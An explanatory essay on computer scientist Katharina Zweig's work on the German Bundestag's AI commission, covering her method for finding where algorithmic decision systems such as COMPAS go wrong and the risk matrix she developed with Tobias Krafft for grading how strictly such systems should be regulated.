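# Katharina Zweig on the German Bundestag's AI commission, 2018–2020: checking and grading algorithmic decision systems

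## The commission and Zweig's place on it

Katharina Zweig is a German computer scientist who studies software used to assess people, such as systems that rate borrowers or estimate whether a prisoner will offend again. From 2018 to 2020 Zweig, then a professor at the Technical University (TU) of Kaiserslautern, sat as an outside expert on a commission that the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, had set up to study artificial intelligence. She brought a procedure for finding where such software goes wrong and a scheme, developed with the computer scientist Tobias Krafft, for deciding how strictly the state should regulate each use of it. It is hard to establish how much of either reached the commission's report, partly because of the way these commissions work.

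### What a commission of inquiry can do

A commission of inquiry (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts that studies one large subject and reports to the Bundestag with recommendations. Separate investigating committees, which have their own article in the constitution, look into scandals. Commissions of inquiry rest only on the Bundestag's rules of procedure, which have provided for them since 1969. Heyer and Liening (2004), in *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages*, a brochure for the general public, trace the idea to a worry in the 1960s that parliament was falling behind the government, which had ever more officials and advisory councils to draw on.

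The Bundestag can set up a commission by simple majority, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The parliamentary groups, each made up of the members from one party or alliance, agree on the experts, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, each names a share of the experts in proportion to its size. According to Heyer and Liening, scientific reputation counts, but the groups also look for people whose general outlook supports their own position. Once appointed, the experts usually feel far less bound to a party line than the politicians do, and even people on the same side argue hard with each other.

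Within the commission, experts have nearly the same rights as members of parliament. They can vote, table motions and attach a dissenting opinion to the report. They cannot chair meetings or serve as the groups' spokespeople, who prepare the agenda and the choice of witnesses with the chair. When the Bundestag debates the report, the experts can only listen from the gallery.

According to the brochure, the commission's staff normally turn the results of discussion into draft text, but experts often write considerable parts themselves and like to find their own wording in the result. Members then discuss and change the drafts, often several times, before the full commission votes. A sentence that began with one expert can therefore become the commission's own, with nothing to show who wrote it.

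The commission's report is not binding. A commission cannot introduce a bill, and the Bundestag may simply take note of its recommendations or refer them to the standing committees. Because reports tend to arrive late in a parliamentary term, it is often left to the next Bundestag to take them up, and it may not do so. On the day the Bundestag created the AI commission, Petra Sitte of Die Linke, the Left party, said she hoped its results would not be filed away and forgotten. By April 2020 the Greens were making a similar point in a parliamentary question, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/18616* (2020). They wanted the government to put the recommendations into practice promptly.

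### The AI commission, 2018 to 2020

In May 2018, the governing coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democratic SPD announced a commission on AI, "social responsibility and economic potential". The decision is available from the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the group of Bavarian conservatives in the Bundestag. By the time the motion reached the floor on 28 June 2018, the liberal FDP and Die Linke had joined as sponsors and the title had been expanded to "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". The Greens also voted for the motion. The far-right AfD did not sponsor it but welcomed the commission.

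That day's speeches, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), range from robot football to brain implants, but some come close to Zweig's subject. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, who went on to chair the commission, described software in Pennsylvania that calculates the risk of reoffending for judges who decide on early release, and objected that skin colour weighed heavily in the result. Sitte asked how to deal with systems whose decision logic people can no longer readily follow. Both politicians raised the matter of algorithmic discrimination three months before the experts took their seats, which is a reason to doubt that Zweig put it on the commission's agenda.

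René Röspel, the SPD's spokesman on the commission, said its task was to study the future effects of AI on society, the economy and working life, and to recommend state action. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, in the presence of the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble. It was unusually large, with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The rules recommend no more than nine members besides those sent by the parliamentary groups, and Heyer and Liening write that commissions before 2004 usually had 22 to 26 members in all. The government planned its own national AI strategy without waiting for the commission. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU had told the Bundestag in June that ministers would present the strategy that autumn, and he saw no harm in the overlap.

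The commission did most of its work behind closed doors, so the public could not hear who argued for what. Commissions of inquiry normally meet this way, on the theory that people speak more soberly and openly without an audience. The Greens had moved to make every meeting public, but the CDU/CSU and SPD voted the motion down, as Lisa Brüßler reported in the weekly *Das Parlament*. Some sessions were public, including one on AI and ethics on 3 June 2019. The agenda, the Deutscher Bundestag's *11. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), lists a talk by Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg on justice and freedom from discrimination.

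The subject was too broad for all 38 members to cover together, so they split into six project groups: business; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one. Three project groups had provisional summaries ready by 19 December 2019, the halfway point of the commission's work according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019). The members presented their results in a live broadcast on 28 September 2020, and the report appeared on 28 October as Bundestag paper 19/23700.

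The commission's report runs to about 800 pages. Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist among the experts, and Röspel found it so hard to navigate that they compiled a shorter version for trade unionists. In their introduction, Schröder and Röspel (2020) count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to those opinions. They also explain the report's layout, which affects where Zweig could have had influence. Each project group has its own part, and a general part before these covers matters that concern all the groups, including discrimination and the handling of risk. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, said the recommendations were addressed to the Bundestag, the federal government, the states and the European Union.

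### Zweig's work before the appointment, and the seat

Zweig had been a professor of computer science at Kaiserslautern since 2012 and led the Algorithm Accountability Lab there, a research group that examines how people use algorithms and how others might keep a check on them. Zweig had also helped to found AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions. Before the general election of 2017, the two worked with a group of the state authorities that supervise broadcasting to study how far Google tailored its search results to the individual user. The results varied much less than expected. According to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018), the results of searches for politicians differed on average by only one or two links. The researchers could measure this without Google's code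 by comparing the results that users received. Such testing from outside, known as black-box analysis, remained part of what Zweig recommended later.

Zweig also taught at Kaiserslautern, where she had helped to set up a degree course in socioinformatics that she still called unique in Germany in 2019. Its students learn to model, analyse and design software together with the social setting in which people use it. During the commission's term, Zweig wrote a handout for the other members and a book for general readers. In 2019 she co-founded a consultancy, Trusted AI GmbH, with Krafft among the partners. It offers workshops to works councils, ministries and managers, and supports organisations when they buy and introduce AI.

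The parliamentary group of Die Linke almost certainly nominated Zweig. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a roster with one row for each parliamentary group, lists her twice in the row of Die Linke, where the other expert is Florian Butollo. The roster does not explicitly state that the rows follow the nominations of experts, but two checks support this inference. First, the experts the SPD presented to the press in September 2018, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor*, included the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin and Schröder, who are both in the SPD row. Second, not counting members of parliament, the roster has seven experts in the CDU/CSU row, four in the SPD row and two in each of the other four, which adds up to the commission's 19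 experts. Groups often nominate outsiders, so the nomination does not make Zweig a party politician.

As of 12 June 2020, the date of the roster, Zweig sat in two project groups:

| Project group | Fields | Zweig's capacity | Full member for Die Linke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, AI and the State | administration, security, infrastructure | deputy member | Anke Domscheit-Berg, who also chaired the group |
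| 6, AI and Media | social media, opinion formation, democracy | deputy member | Petra Sitte |

Zweig was a deputy only in the project groups. In the commission itself, where experts have no deputies, she was a full member with a vote. Her smaller role in the project groups was largely due to the limited number of seats, since Die Linke had one full seat and one deputy's seat in each of the six groups. It chose to give all six full seats to members of parliament, whereas the FDP, with the same allotment, gave four of its six to experts. Deputies in the commission may attend and speak but vote only when the full member is away. If the project groups followed the same rule, Zweig could speak in both of her groups but would rarely have had a vote in either.

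Zweig was not a member of the project group on work, education and research, although it dealt with AI in employment and welfare offices and she took one of her favourite examples from that field.

### Scores, classes and learned rules

At the first meeting, Schäuble told the members that AI would write poetry and that it would reward and punish. In *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*, a set of slides for a council on digital development and culture, Zweig (2019) summarised this as two fears that rhyme in German: *sie wird dichten* (it will write verse) and *sie wird richten* (it will sit in judgement). Her proposals to the commission address the fear that AI will judge people.

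An algorithmic decision system, or ADM system, is software that turns data about a person or a case into a score or a category, which somebody then uses to make a decision. For example, SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, scores people on how reliably they are likely to pay, and landlords and banks look at the score. Car insurers use categories. They put each driver into a class, which helps to set the premium.

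Scores easily turn into classes once somebody sets a cut-off. Zweig's slides describe a system that the Austrian employment service, AMS, was testing at the time to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work from their data. Anyone with a probability above 66 per cent of working at least 90 unsubsidised days within seven months goes into the top class and needs no further help. Anyone with a probability below 25 per cent of working 180 such days within 24 months goes into the bottom class, where the service considers job-support measures pointless. Everyone else goes in the middle and gets the measures. A person at 24 per cent and a person at 26 per cent may therefore receive quite different treatment, although they are practically alike.

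People can write the rules in an ADM system, or software can derive them from past cases, which makes it a learned system. For example, a table that anyone can look up sets a German motorist's no-claims class by the number of accident-free years. In a learned system, a lender might supply the records of thousands of former borrowers, including who repaid and who did not, and the software works out which features were associated with not repaying. The method need not be exotic. The AMS system uses logistic regression, an old statistical method that gives each item of data a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. It still counts as learned because the weights come from data on earlier job seekers and were not set by hand.

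Those earlier cases, with their known outcomes, are the training data. Zweig explained them with a game in which the audience plays a support vector machine, a learning method that separates two groups of data points with a line. Each point on a chart represents a person, placed by their levels of two invented substances, Sanftosan and Kriminolin, and marked as a criminal or an innocent citizen. The players draw a line between the two groups, then judge a new person, Frau Müller, with 5.5 of Sanftosan and 4.0 of Kriminolin, by the side of the line on which she falls. The line serves as the rule even though nobody has stated one, and different points would have produced a different line.

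The commission adopted a slightly different definition. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the report uses "AI system" as a synonym for learning AI systems, which train on data and continuously adapt the way they work. Zweig's definition requires only that the rules come from past data, so it also covers a system that learns once and then applies the same rule for years. But her interest was much narrower than the commission's. She saw problems only in systems that both learn and make decisions about people. In her view, software that sorts parts on a production line generally needs no special technical oversight, even if it learns.

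Zweig uses the last of the basic terms, "socio-informatic system", for the program together with its data, the people who use it, the people it assesses and the social question it is supposed to settle. At the employment service, the system includes both the job seeker and the caseworker, who has to discuss the classification with the job seeker and can move them into a higher class. Zweig thought the technical description of the AMS system was almost exemplary because the method and the input data were public. She still had other questions, including how the contract had come to be put out to tender, what exactly the service wanted to improve in the whole process of finding people work, and how anyone would measure the improvement.

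## How to find where a learned decision system goes wrong

Zweig follows the choices that people make when they build and use a learned system, and looks for the usual mistake at each one. She calls this sequence the long chain of responsibilities. Scientists design the learning algorithm, data scientists choose the training data and decide what to measure, and a person or an institution interprets the result and acts on it. In its handout for the commission, Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab warned that so many people make so many decisions that keeping track of them is difficult, though not impossible.

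The method is older than the commission. In *Funktionsweise und Fehlerquellen bei selbstlernenden Algorithmen*, Zweig (2017) used the prediction of reoffending to explain where such systems err. The handout's reading list starts with *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err"), a 2018 study that Zweig wrote with Fischer and Lischka for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. In *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no tact"), a book for general readers, Zweig (2019) argued that only two points in the chain require technical knowledge and that lay people can and should have a say at every point. The English edition, *Awkward Intelligence*, followed in 2022.

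### From the question to the verdict

The chain begins with the social question of what the system should decide and whether a machine should decide it at all. Courts in some US states, for example, use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its makers conceived it in 1998 as a broad tool that would also identify what help offenders needed. Zweig and Krafft report in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen* that some states use such predictions after release, to give scarce therapy places to the people at highest risk, while others use them before sentencing. A high score may therefore get a person treatment in one state and a longer sentence in another. The typical error at this stage is to use a score meant for one question to answer a different one. A sign of this error is that nobody in charge can say what they wanted the system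 to improve.

Next, somebody has to turn the aim into something a computer can count, which computer scientists call operationalisation. Zweig gives the example of software that assigns children to schools so that their journeys are short, which could mean short on average or short for every child. With invented figures, three journeys of 5, 5 and 50 minutes average 20 minutes, while three of 22 minutes average 22, so software that minimises the average picks the plan with the 50-minute journey. The mistake doesn't show in the system's own figures, because the average really is lower, so somebody has to look at individual cases. The result also depends on whether the journey times are ideal or real, and whether they include the walk to the bus stop. Zweig's rule that the measure, the model of the problem and the algorithm must fit together is called the OMA principle, after the German initials.

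Zweig (2019), in *KI als Dichter und Richter*, a set of slides on what works councils should demand, lists several problems with data: records that leave out women and minorities, records that already contain prejudice, and groups of very unequal size. The slides cite Amazon, which scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Deleting the column for sex does not necessarily help. If a long period without work usually means something different for women than for men, a system without data on sex will apply the more common pattern to everyone. Zweig therefore recommends training the system both with and without the sensitive data and comparing the results.

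Outsiders can often detect discrimination without the code. Zweig told the interviewer Martin Orth in *Good algorithm, bad algorithm* (2019) that comparing the results for people of different ages or religions is enough. But outsiders need real cases for this comparison. Although the Austrian employment service's method was public, they could only test it with made-up job seekers. Zweig pointed out that they did not know who the real job seekers were, so they could not work out how women or older people were distributed across the three classes.

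The learning method determines what kind of rule the system can find. Some methods draw a straight line, while others search for combinations of features that go together with the outcome. Both find correlations, which people easily mistake for facts about an individual. If a system gives an applicant a 70 per cent chance of success, that means 70 out of 100 people with the same data succeeded. Zweig says such rules are almost "algorithmically legitimised prejudices". To see whether a rule holds beyond the training data, testers run the system on new records whose outcomes they know but have withheld from it.

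The design team then usually picks one of several dozen quality measures. A bad choice can make a poor system look excellent. Zweig's slides mention an American system for identifying terrorists with a reported false-positive rate of only 0.008 per cent, the share of innocent people it flags. In a population of 55 million, it would flag 4,400 innocent people in a search for a few hundred terrorists.

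Even a good prediction can cause harm in use. Decision-makers with little attention to spare lean on the score, or they come to regard using the software as best practice and leave the responsibility to it. Some errors are also never discovered. A bank finds out when a borrower it approved fails to repay, but a rejected applicant cannot prove that they would have repaid. Zweig and Krafft considered it an open question how such one-sided feedback affects a system that keeps learning. Zweig advises checking for bias in the humans' decisions, in the machine's, and in those that humans make with the machine's help, because this last kind is what people actually face.

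### Why no line makes fewer than four errors

In the handout, readers make some of these choices themselves in the game with Sanftosan and Kriminolin, which are now two hormones in the blood. They have to draw a straight line that separates convicted criminals from innocent citizens.

Any line drawn between the criminals and the innocent citizens gets at least four people wrong. The handout's own line marks two innocent citizens as criminals and misses two criminals, and at least two other lines also get only four people wrong. Two readers can therefore draw equally good lines and still disagree about a new person near the border.

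But the lines are only equally good if both kinds of error are equally bad. William Blackstone, the 18th-century English jurist, would rather let ten guilty people go free than see one innocent person in jail. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, saw it more or less the other way round. To see how this moves the line, multiply each error by its weight and add up the costs:

cost = (weight of a jailed innocent × innocents jailed) + (weight of a missed criminal × criminals missed)

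The table compares the handout's line with a lenient line and a strict one. The error counts for the lenient and strict lines are illustrative, and so is the weight of ten for Cheney, since the handout gives no number.

| Line | Innocents jailed | Criminals missed | Cost, equal weights | Cost, Blackstone (10 to 1) | Cost, Cheney (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handout's line | 2 | 2 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
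| Lenient line | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Strict line | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60 | 6 |

Blackstone picks the lenient line and Cheney the strict one, and each finds the other's choice about ten times as bad as his own. Neither picks the line with the fewest errors. With these numbers, the lenient line is best if one jailed innocent counts for more than two and a half missed criminals, which is a weaker view than Blackstone's.

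The next question in the handout is whether readers would change their minds if the criminals were terrorists. The algorithm stays the same, but many people would want a different line. Zweig concludes that society has to decide what an AI system should optimise. A programmer who leaves the weights equal is also making that decision, perhaps without noticing.

So far the example has treated the labels on the chart as true, but a real system would take its labels from court convictions, and some would be wrong. Some of the "innocent citizens" are criminals nobody has caught, such as financial fraudsters, and some of the "criminals" are innocent people in prison. The system fits its line to these false labels and then uses that line for all its later judgements.

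The usual test cannot reveal this, because it relies on the same labels. Suppose one of the two criminals the line misses is actually an innocent prisoner. The line classified this person correctly, but the test counts an error. A designer who moves the line to catch the prisoner will improve the test score but make the system worse.

### Reoffending scores in American courts

The book opens with a real case, COMPAS. American states had understandable reasons to try such software. Zweig writes that the United States holds 20 per cent of the world's officially reported prisoners, and that African Americans are about six times as likely as whites to be imprisoned. Zweig and Krafft also cite research in which judges took fewer risks on early release as the day went on, and more again after lunch. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union called for risk assessment at every stage of the process,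 hoping it would make decisions more objective. By 2018 it had signed a demand to end assessments before trial.

The makers of COMPAS advertise that about 70 per cent of its decisions are correct. Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, checked this on records published by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, which included each offender's score and whether they reoffended. They got the same 70 per cent, but found that the figure was of little use in court. The measure behind it, ROC AUC, compares every person who reoffended with every person who did not, and counts how often the reoffender has the higher score. That suits an employer choosing between two candidates, but a judge is assessing a single defendant and needs to know how many people with such a high score go on to reoffend.

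Krafft and Zweig show the difference with an invented ranking of 100 people by score. The ten who reoffend are in places 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. There are 900 possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, and the reoffender ranks higher in 630 of them, or 70 per cent. But if the top ten form the high-risk class, only two of them reoffend. That is twice the average for ten people picked at random, but the label "high risk" is still wrong for eight of the ten.

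In the real data, Krafft and Zweig found that about 50 per cent of the high-risk class reoffended, and about 20 per cent when the prediction concerned serious crimes. In the book, Zweig puts these figures at just over 70 per cent and about 25 per cent. For ordinary crimes, her slides from May 2019 give 70 per cent and those from July 2019 give 50 per cent. The figures may differ because the high-risk class is defined differently. The 2018 paper sets the size of the class by the number of people who reoffended, while the book uses the program's highest risk category. The figure for ordinary crimes is therefore unsettled, but the figure for serious crimes is low in every version.

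Zweig wrote that guessing with the general reoffending rates in mind would have been only slightly worse than COMPAS's prediction. The publisher of the English edition goes further, advertising it with the claim that the prediction is "no better than simple guesswork". She also cites a more damaging finding by other researchers, that lay people predict about as well as COMPAS. She objects to its questionnaire too, which asks whether parents or siblings have broken the law and whether the parents divorced early. Nobody can change these facts about themselves, whereas motorists can improve their insurance class by driving safely.

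The best-known dispute about COMPAS concerns race. ProPublica looked at about 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and found that the program wrongly put African Americans in the high-risk class far more often than whites, which it called unfair. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. COMPAS passed the test equivant preferred, under which a system is fair if the people in each class reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. For example, if 60 per cent of all the people in class 8 reoffend, then 60 per cent of the African Americans and 60 per cent of the whites in it should do so.

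Both demands are reasonable, but the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a system can rarely satisfy both when two groups reoffend at different rates. Zweig and Krafft explain why with a blue and a yellow group. They start with an empty high-risk class and fill it with batches of six people from the same group, five who will reoffend and one who will not, so that high-risk people of either colour are equally likely to reoffend. They stop when about 22 per cent of those left in each group are reoffenders. This takes six batches for the blue group and four for the yellow, because the blue group starts with a higher rate.

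| | Blue group | Yellow group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 135 |
| Reoffenders | 45 (43%) | 45 (33%) |
| Reoffenders in the high-risk class | 30 of 36 (83%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Reoffenders among the rest | 15 of 69 (22%) | 25 of 111 (23%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly in the high-risk class | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 90 (4%) |

The result is fair by equivant's standard. Yet among people who do not reoffend, blue people are more than twice as likely as yellow people to be classed as high-risk. ProPublica objected to this kind of disparity.

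Zweig and Krafft take such contradictory demands as a sign that a situation does not suit an algorithmic system. This is not entirely convincing, because they also write that human experts face the same choice. A judge without the software still has to favour one kind of fairness over the other, though less visibly. Their other suggestion, to use several systems from different teams so that decision-makers see more than one assessment, fits the finding better.

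### What Zweig wants readers to do

Zweig wrote the book to get people to intervene. They should first check whether a system decides about people, about resources that affect people, or about their chances of taking part in society. Zweig calls this filter the "algoscope". Software that sorts parts meets none of these criteria, so readers don't need to examine it further. If a system meets any of them, employees, students, consumers and citizens can object to it and demand a part in its development, since their own employer, university, insurer or government will be using it.

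Politicians therefore have to decide which systems to supervise closely and which to rule out. Zweig rejects a general inspection agency for all algorithms, which Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier proposed in 2013, because most algorithms do not need one. How strict the supervision should be depends on the possible harm and on how well people can defend themselves. Krafft and Zweig turned these two criteria into a graded scheme. Zweig would leave much of the work to existing bodies, such as consumer organisations, media authorities and works councils, provided they hire their own data scientists. Before using a system to predict reoffending, society would first have to decide whether it wants such predictions at all, and then whether it is worse to miss a reoffender or to suspect someone who has reformed.

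This is a lot to expect of individuals. Employees can turn to their works council, but rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved. Zweig uses them in her slides as an example of people who cannot disprove a prediction.

The book sold well enough to reach at least a sixth printing, and both the Frankfurt book fair and the publisher of the English edition call it a bestseller. Neither is disinterested, and sales do not show whether experts accepted the argument.

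### Rules that people write

In the handout, Zweig's lab defended her view that essentially only learned systems that judge people are problematic, arguing that the benefit to society and the criteria are both clear for credit scores and car insurance. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a strong counterexample. From 2015 the Australian government used software to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare. The software applied a rule that officials had chosen, and had learned nothing from data. The rule spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

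Suppose somebody earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their annual income is 26,000 dollars, so the rule counts 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those without work. The person appears to have hidden income and gets a demand for repayment. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 such debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

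Anyone could have understood Robodebt's rule, and it still did enormous harm. The handout's claim is therefore too narrow as an account of which systems hurt people. It is more accurate about which systems need a special technical inspection, because Robodebt had no training data or learning method to examine. The rest of Zweig's chain applies equally well to hand-written rules. Officials measured average income when they should have measured actual income, then left recipients to prove the software wrong. The algoscope would also have covered the scheme, since it selects systems by what they decide, regardless of where their rules came from.

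### Language models

In her next book, *Die KI war's!* ("It was the AI!", Heyne, 2023), Zweig first asks how one justifies a decision, then whether Apple's credit card was a case of pure sexism. She uses such cases to explain how people can recognise wrong decisions by machines and defend themselves against them. Chatbots make the question of reasons harder, because they can produce a fluent justification for almost any verdict. Her 2025 book is titled *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does AI know that it knows nothing?").

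In a 2026 SAATKORN podcast, *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, Zweig argued that machines have no intelligence and that people merely read it into them. She said language models sound like experts without understanding anything, and are particularly unsuited to recruitment, where decisions involve value judgements. She expected the hype about language models to collapse and feared that this would hurt more valuable uses of AI.

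The worry about recruitment is that a recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank applicants skips most of the chain. Nobody has defined success in the job, selected records of former employees or chosen a quality measure for this purpose, so a works council has much less to inspect.

The claim about understanding is harder to defend. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. They had to write out full proofs, and the contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's. The models did more than sound like experts, even if one refuses to call this intelligence. The result matters less for Zweig's point about value judgements. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but people who agree on all the facts about two applicants can still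 disagree about which of them deserves the job.

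## How to decide how strictly a system should be regulated

Checking every link in Zweig's chain takes time and money, and most software doesn't need it. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), Krafft and Zweig (2019) proposed a way to decide how much to check each system. They feared that checking every system equally would tie up staff in government and companies and hold back useful products, so they wanted the strictest duties to apply to as few systems as possible.

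In their procedure, an assessor first estimates how much harm wrong judgements could do, then asks how easily people can get a wrong judgement reviewed, and finally reads the regulation class off a chart called the risk matrix.

### Estimating the harm

The harm has two parts:

total harm = sum of the harms to individuals + any further harm to society

The second part can be far larger than the first. A fake news story in a social media feed wastes a few seconds of one reader's time, but large numbers of such stories can damage trust in a government or in democracy. Credit scoring can do serious harm of both kinds. Someone with a wrong score may be unable to build a house. If scores are generally too generous, banks will eventually stop lending, and if they are too harsh, the economy loses opportunities. The study gives no unit for either part, so nobody can calculate the sum, but it can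 be used to organise a discussion.

The assessor first lists everyone who could suffer, cause, increase or reduce the harm, then considers how people will change their behaviour once the system is running. Krafft and Zweig use airline seat-allocation software to show why this matters. In a passenger survey, 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18 per cent. Being separated is annoying but does each passenger little harm. The Royal Aeronautical Society then looked at evacuations, in which separated families run towards each other, sometimes against the escape route, and slow everybody down. Krafft and Zweig concluded that the software needs permanent monitoring.

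It's a good example, but it also shows a weakness of the procedure, which only catches such a harm if a participant thinks of evacuations.

### Getting a second opinion

A shopper who gets silly recommendations can go to another shop, but someone who faces a monopoly has no alternative. A right of appeal can make up for this. For example, some German states already check income tax returns automatically. Taxpayers cannot choose another tax office, but they can object and have a human official review the case. Krafft and Zweig think a person should carry out this second assessment whenever the matter is important.

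On the matrix, harm increases from left to right and review becomes harder from top to bottom. Product recommendations are in the green corner at the top left, and the most dangerous uses are in the red corner at the bottom right. Five regulation classes, numbered 0 to 4, divide the space between them. Krafft and Zweig report that having five classes had held up in several years of discussions with experts, but they wanted to test it further.

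### What each class requires

The duties are of two kinds: transparency, which means that the operator provides information, and traceability, which means that an overseer can check it. For example, an operator provides transparency by naming the sources of the training data and makes that claim traceable by handing over the data.

| Class | What the operator must disclose | What overseers must be able to check |
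|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely; they investigate when they suspect a problem |
| 1 | The quality measure and the system's result on it, the learning method, and the system's role in the decision | The system's behaviour from outside, through an interface for black-box analysis |
| 2 | The features in the training and input data, and where the data come from | The claimed quality, by recalculating it from the system's results |
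| 3 | Everything, in a form that experts can follow in a reasonable time | The training data, the learning process and individual decisions; the system may use only explainable methods |
| 4 | No learned system allowed, unless its benefit provably outweighs the risk | |

Each class includes the duties of the classes below it, so a class 3 system must also offer the class 1 interface.

The biggest step is to class 3. Overseers get the training data and settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network, so that they can repeat the training. Alternatively, they get a certified copy of the program code. But code alone can be useless. In 2017 France published its tax calculation software, with over 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions, in a home-made language called "m". It did not publish the compiler needed to run the program, and participants in a hackathon had to supply one.

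Class 3 also restricts the learning method. According to Krafft and Zweig, most researchers would accept linear regression, logistic regression and single decision trees as explainable, provided the data do not have too many features. Neural networks did not qualify, given the research at the time.

### One technology, several classes

The study's main example is the recommender system, which sorts items for each user according to past behaviour. The same technique can fall into different classes depending on how it is used.

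A recommender for clothing advertisements belongs in class 0, because a bad suggestion does hardly any harm and the customer can shop elsewhere. If someone suspects that it shows one group more expensive clothes than another, analysts can compare the average prices and test whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. If it is, the authorities can act as they would against any other deception of consumers, and the system may move up to class 1.

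A search engine with little personalisation belongs in class 1. Krafft and Zweig checked how far Google already met the duties of that class. Google had published more than 150 pages of instructions for the people who rate its search results, and had explained that the search process was fully automatic. But it kept the rating results secret and revealed hardly anything about its learning method.

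The same technique falls in class 2 when it is used for job advertisements, because software that shows certain vacancies only to young people may break age discrimination law. Krafft and Zweig used the German job site StepStone as their example. They found no published account of its training data, its quality measure or its performance, so outsiders could not check whether it discriminated.

A system that chooses which voters see which election advertisements belongs in class 3. German broadcasting law regulates political parties' access to airtime, and Krafft and Zweig wanted the same principle to apply online. A system that gives one party too little exposure, deliberately or not, could do enormous harm to society. The operator would therefore have to prove that the system treats parties equally, and a state body with access to the training data and the system would check the proof.

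Krafft and Zweig's example for class 4 was the "citizen score" that China was expected to introduce from 2020. As they understood the plans in 2019, the state would combine data on matters such as loan repayments, social contacts, criminal offences and movements into one number for each citizen. People with low scores could lose the right to travel abroad or practise certain professions. The possible harm was enormous, and nobody could get a second opinion because the state would run the only scoring system. Krafft and Zweig feared digital totalitarianism, and a more accurate score would hardly have prevented it.

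### Why Facebook's feed ranked above Google's search

The search engine's place in class 1 is based on the 2017 study of Google by Zweig's lab and AlgorithmWatch, for which more than 4,000 people donated their search results. The researchers wanted to know whether Google could create a "filter bubble", the internet activist Eli Pariser's term for software showing people mainly news that fits their views. Krafft and Zweig break the theory down into four conditions: people rely on one source or several with the same slant, the source personalises its content, different people therefore get entirely different information, and the subject is sensitive, such as politics. The data donation tested the second condition, personalisation.

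*Filterblase geplatzt?*, by Krafft, Gamer and colleagues, reported a difference of only one or two links per search for a politician, which left little room for personalisation. The later journal article, *What did you see?*, considers the chance of a filter bubble in these data negligible. Even the remaining differences were not necessarily due to personalisation. The project's 2018 report, also titled *What did you see?*, distinguishes personalisation from regionalisation, in which a search engine selects pages for everyone in the same area.

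The finding did not clear Google in general, because the donors were volunteers and the searches concerned one election campaign. Krafft and Zweig made the low rating conditional on continued testing with representative users and many kinds of search. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) still found no academic consensus on whether filter bubbles exist.

Krafft and Zweig put Facebook's news feed in class 2 because, for technical and data protection reasons, outsiders could hardly test it in the same way. They had not shown that the feed was more one-sided than Google's results, but their rule is to assume the worst wherever information is missing. This rule gives operators a good reason to open their systems to testing, which Krafft and Zweig advise them to do voluntarily. But it can also put a harmless system in a high class simply because nobody can examine it.

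### From switching provider to "agency loss"

The harm axis changed little over the years, but the other axis changed twice. In the 2018 handout for the commission, it measured how easily a person could switch to another system. By that standard, every system run by a state monopoly scores badly, even one with a good appeals procedure. The 2019 study corrected this by counting any review of the decision, including one by a human official.

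Krafft and Zweig developed the next version with Pascal König, a social scientist at Kaiserslautern. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, which the journal *Regulation & Governance* accepted in October 2020, borrows a model that economists use for delegation. In that model, a principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more and may have other interests. In the paper, the principal is the person judged, even if that person never asked for a judgement. The agent is the system, together with those who commission, design and run it. A job applicant has no right to the job, but can legitimately expect the software not to discriminate by gender.

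"Agency loss" is the gap between how the system behaves and how it would behave if it met such expectations. The second axis now measures how large this gap could be. It could be larger if people cannot switch, if they cannot judge the result for themselves, if the system is complex enough to learn rules nobody foresaw, or if no human checks its decisions.

The change matters for the job site. An older job seeker can easily visit a rival site, so the risk looks fairly small on the 2018 axis. But people cannot object to not being shown an advertisement they don't know about, and the 2020 axis takes this into account.

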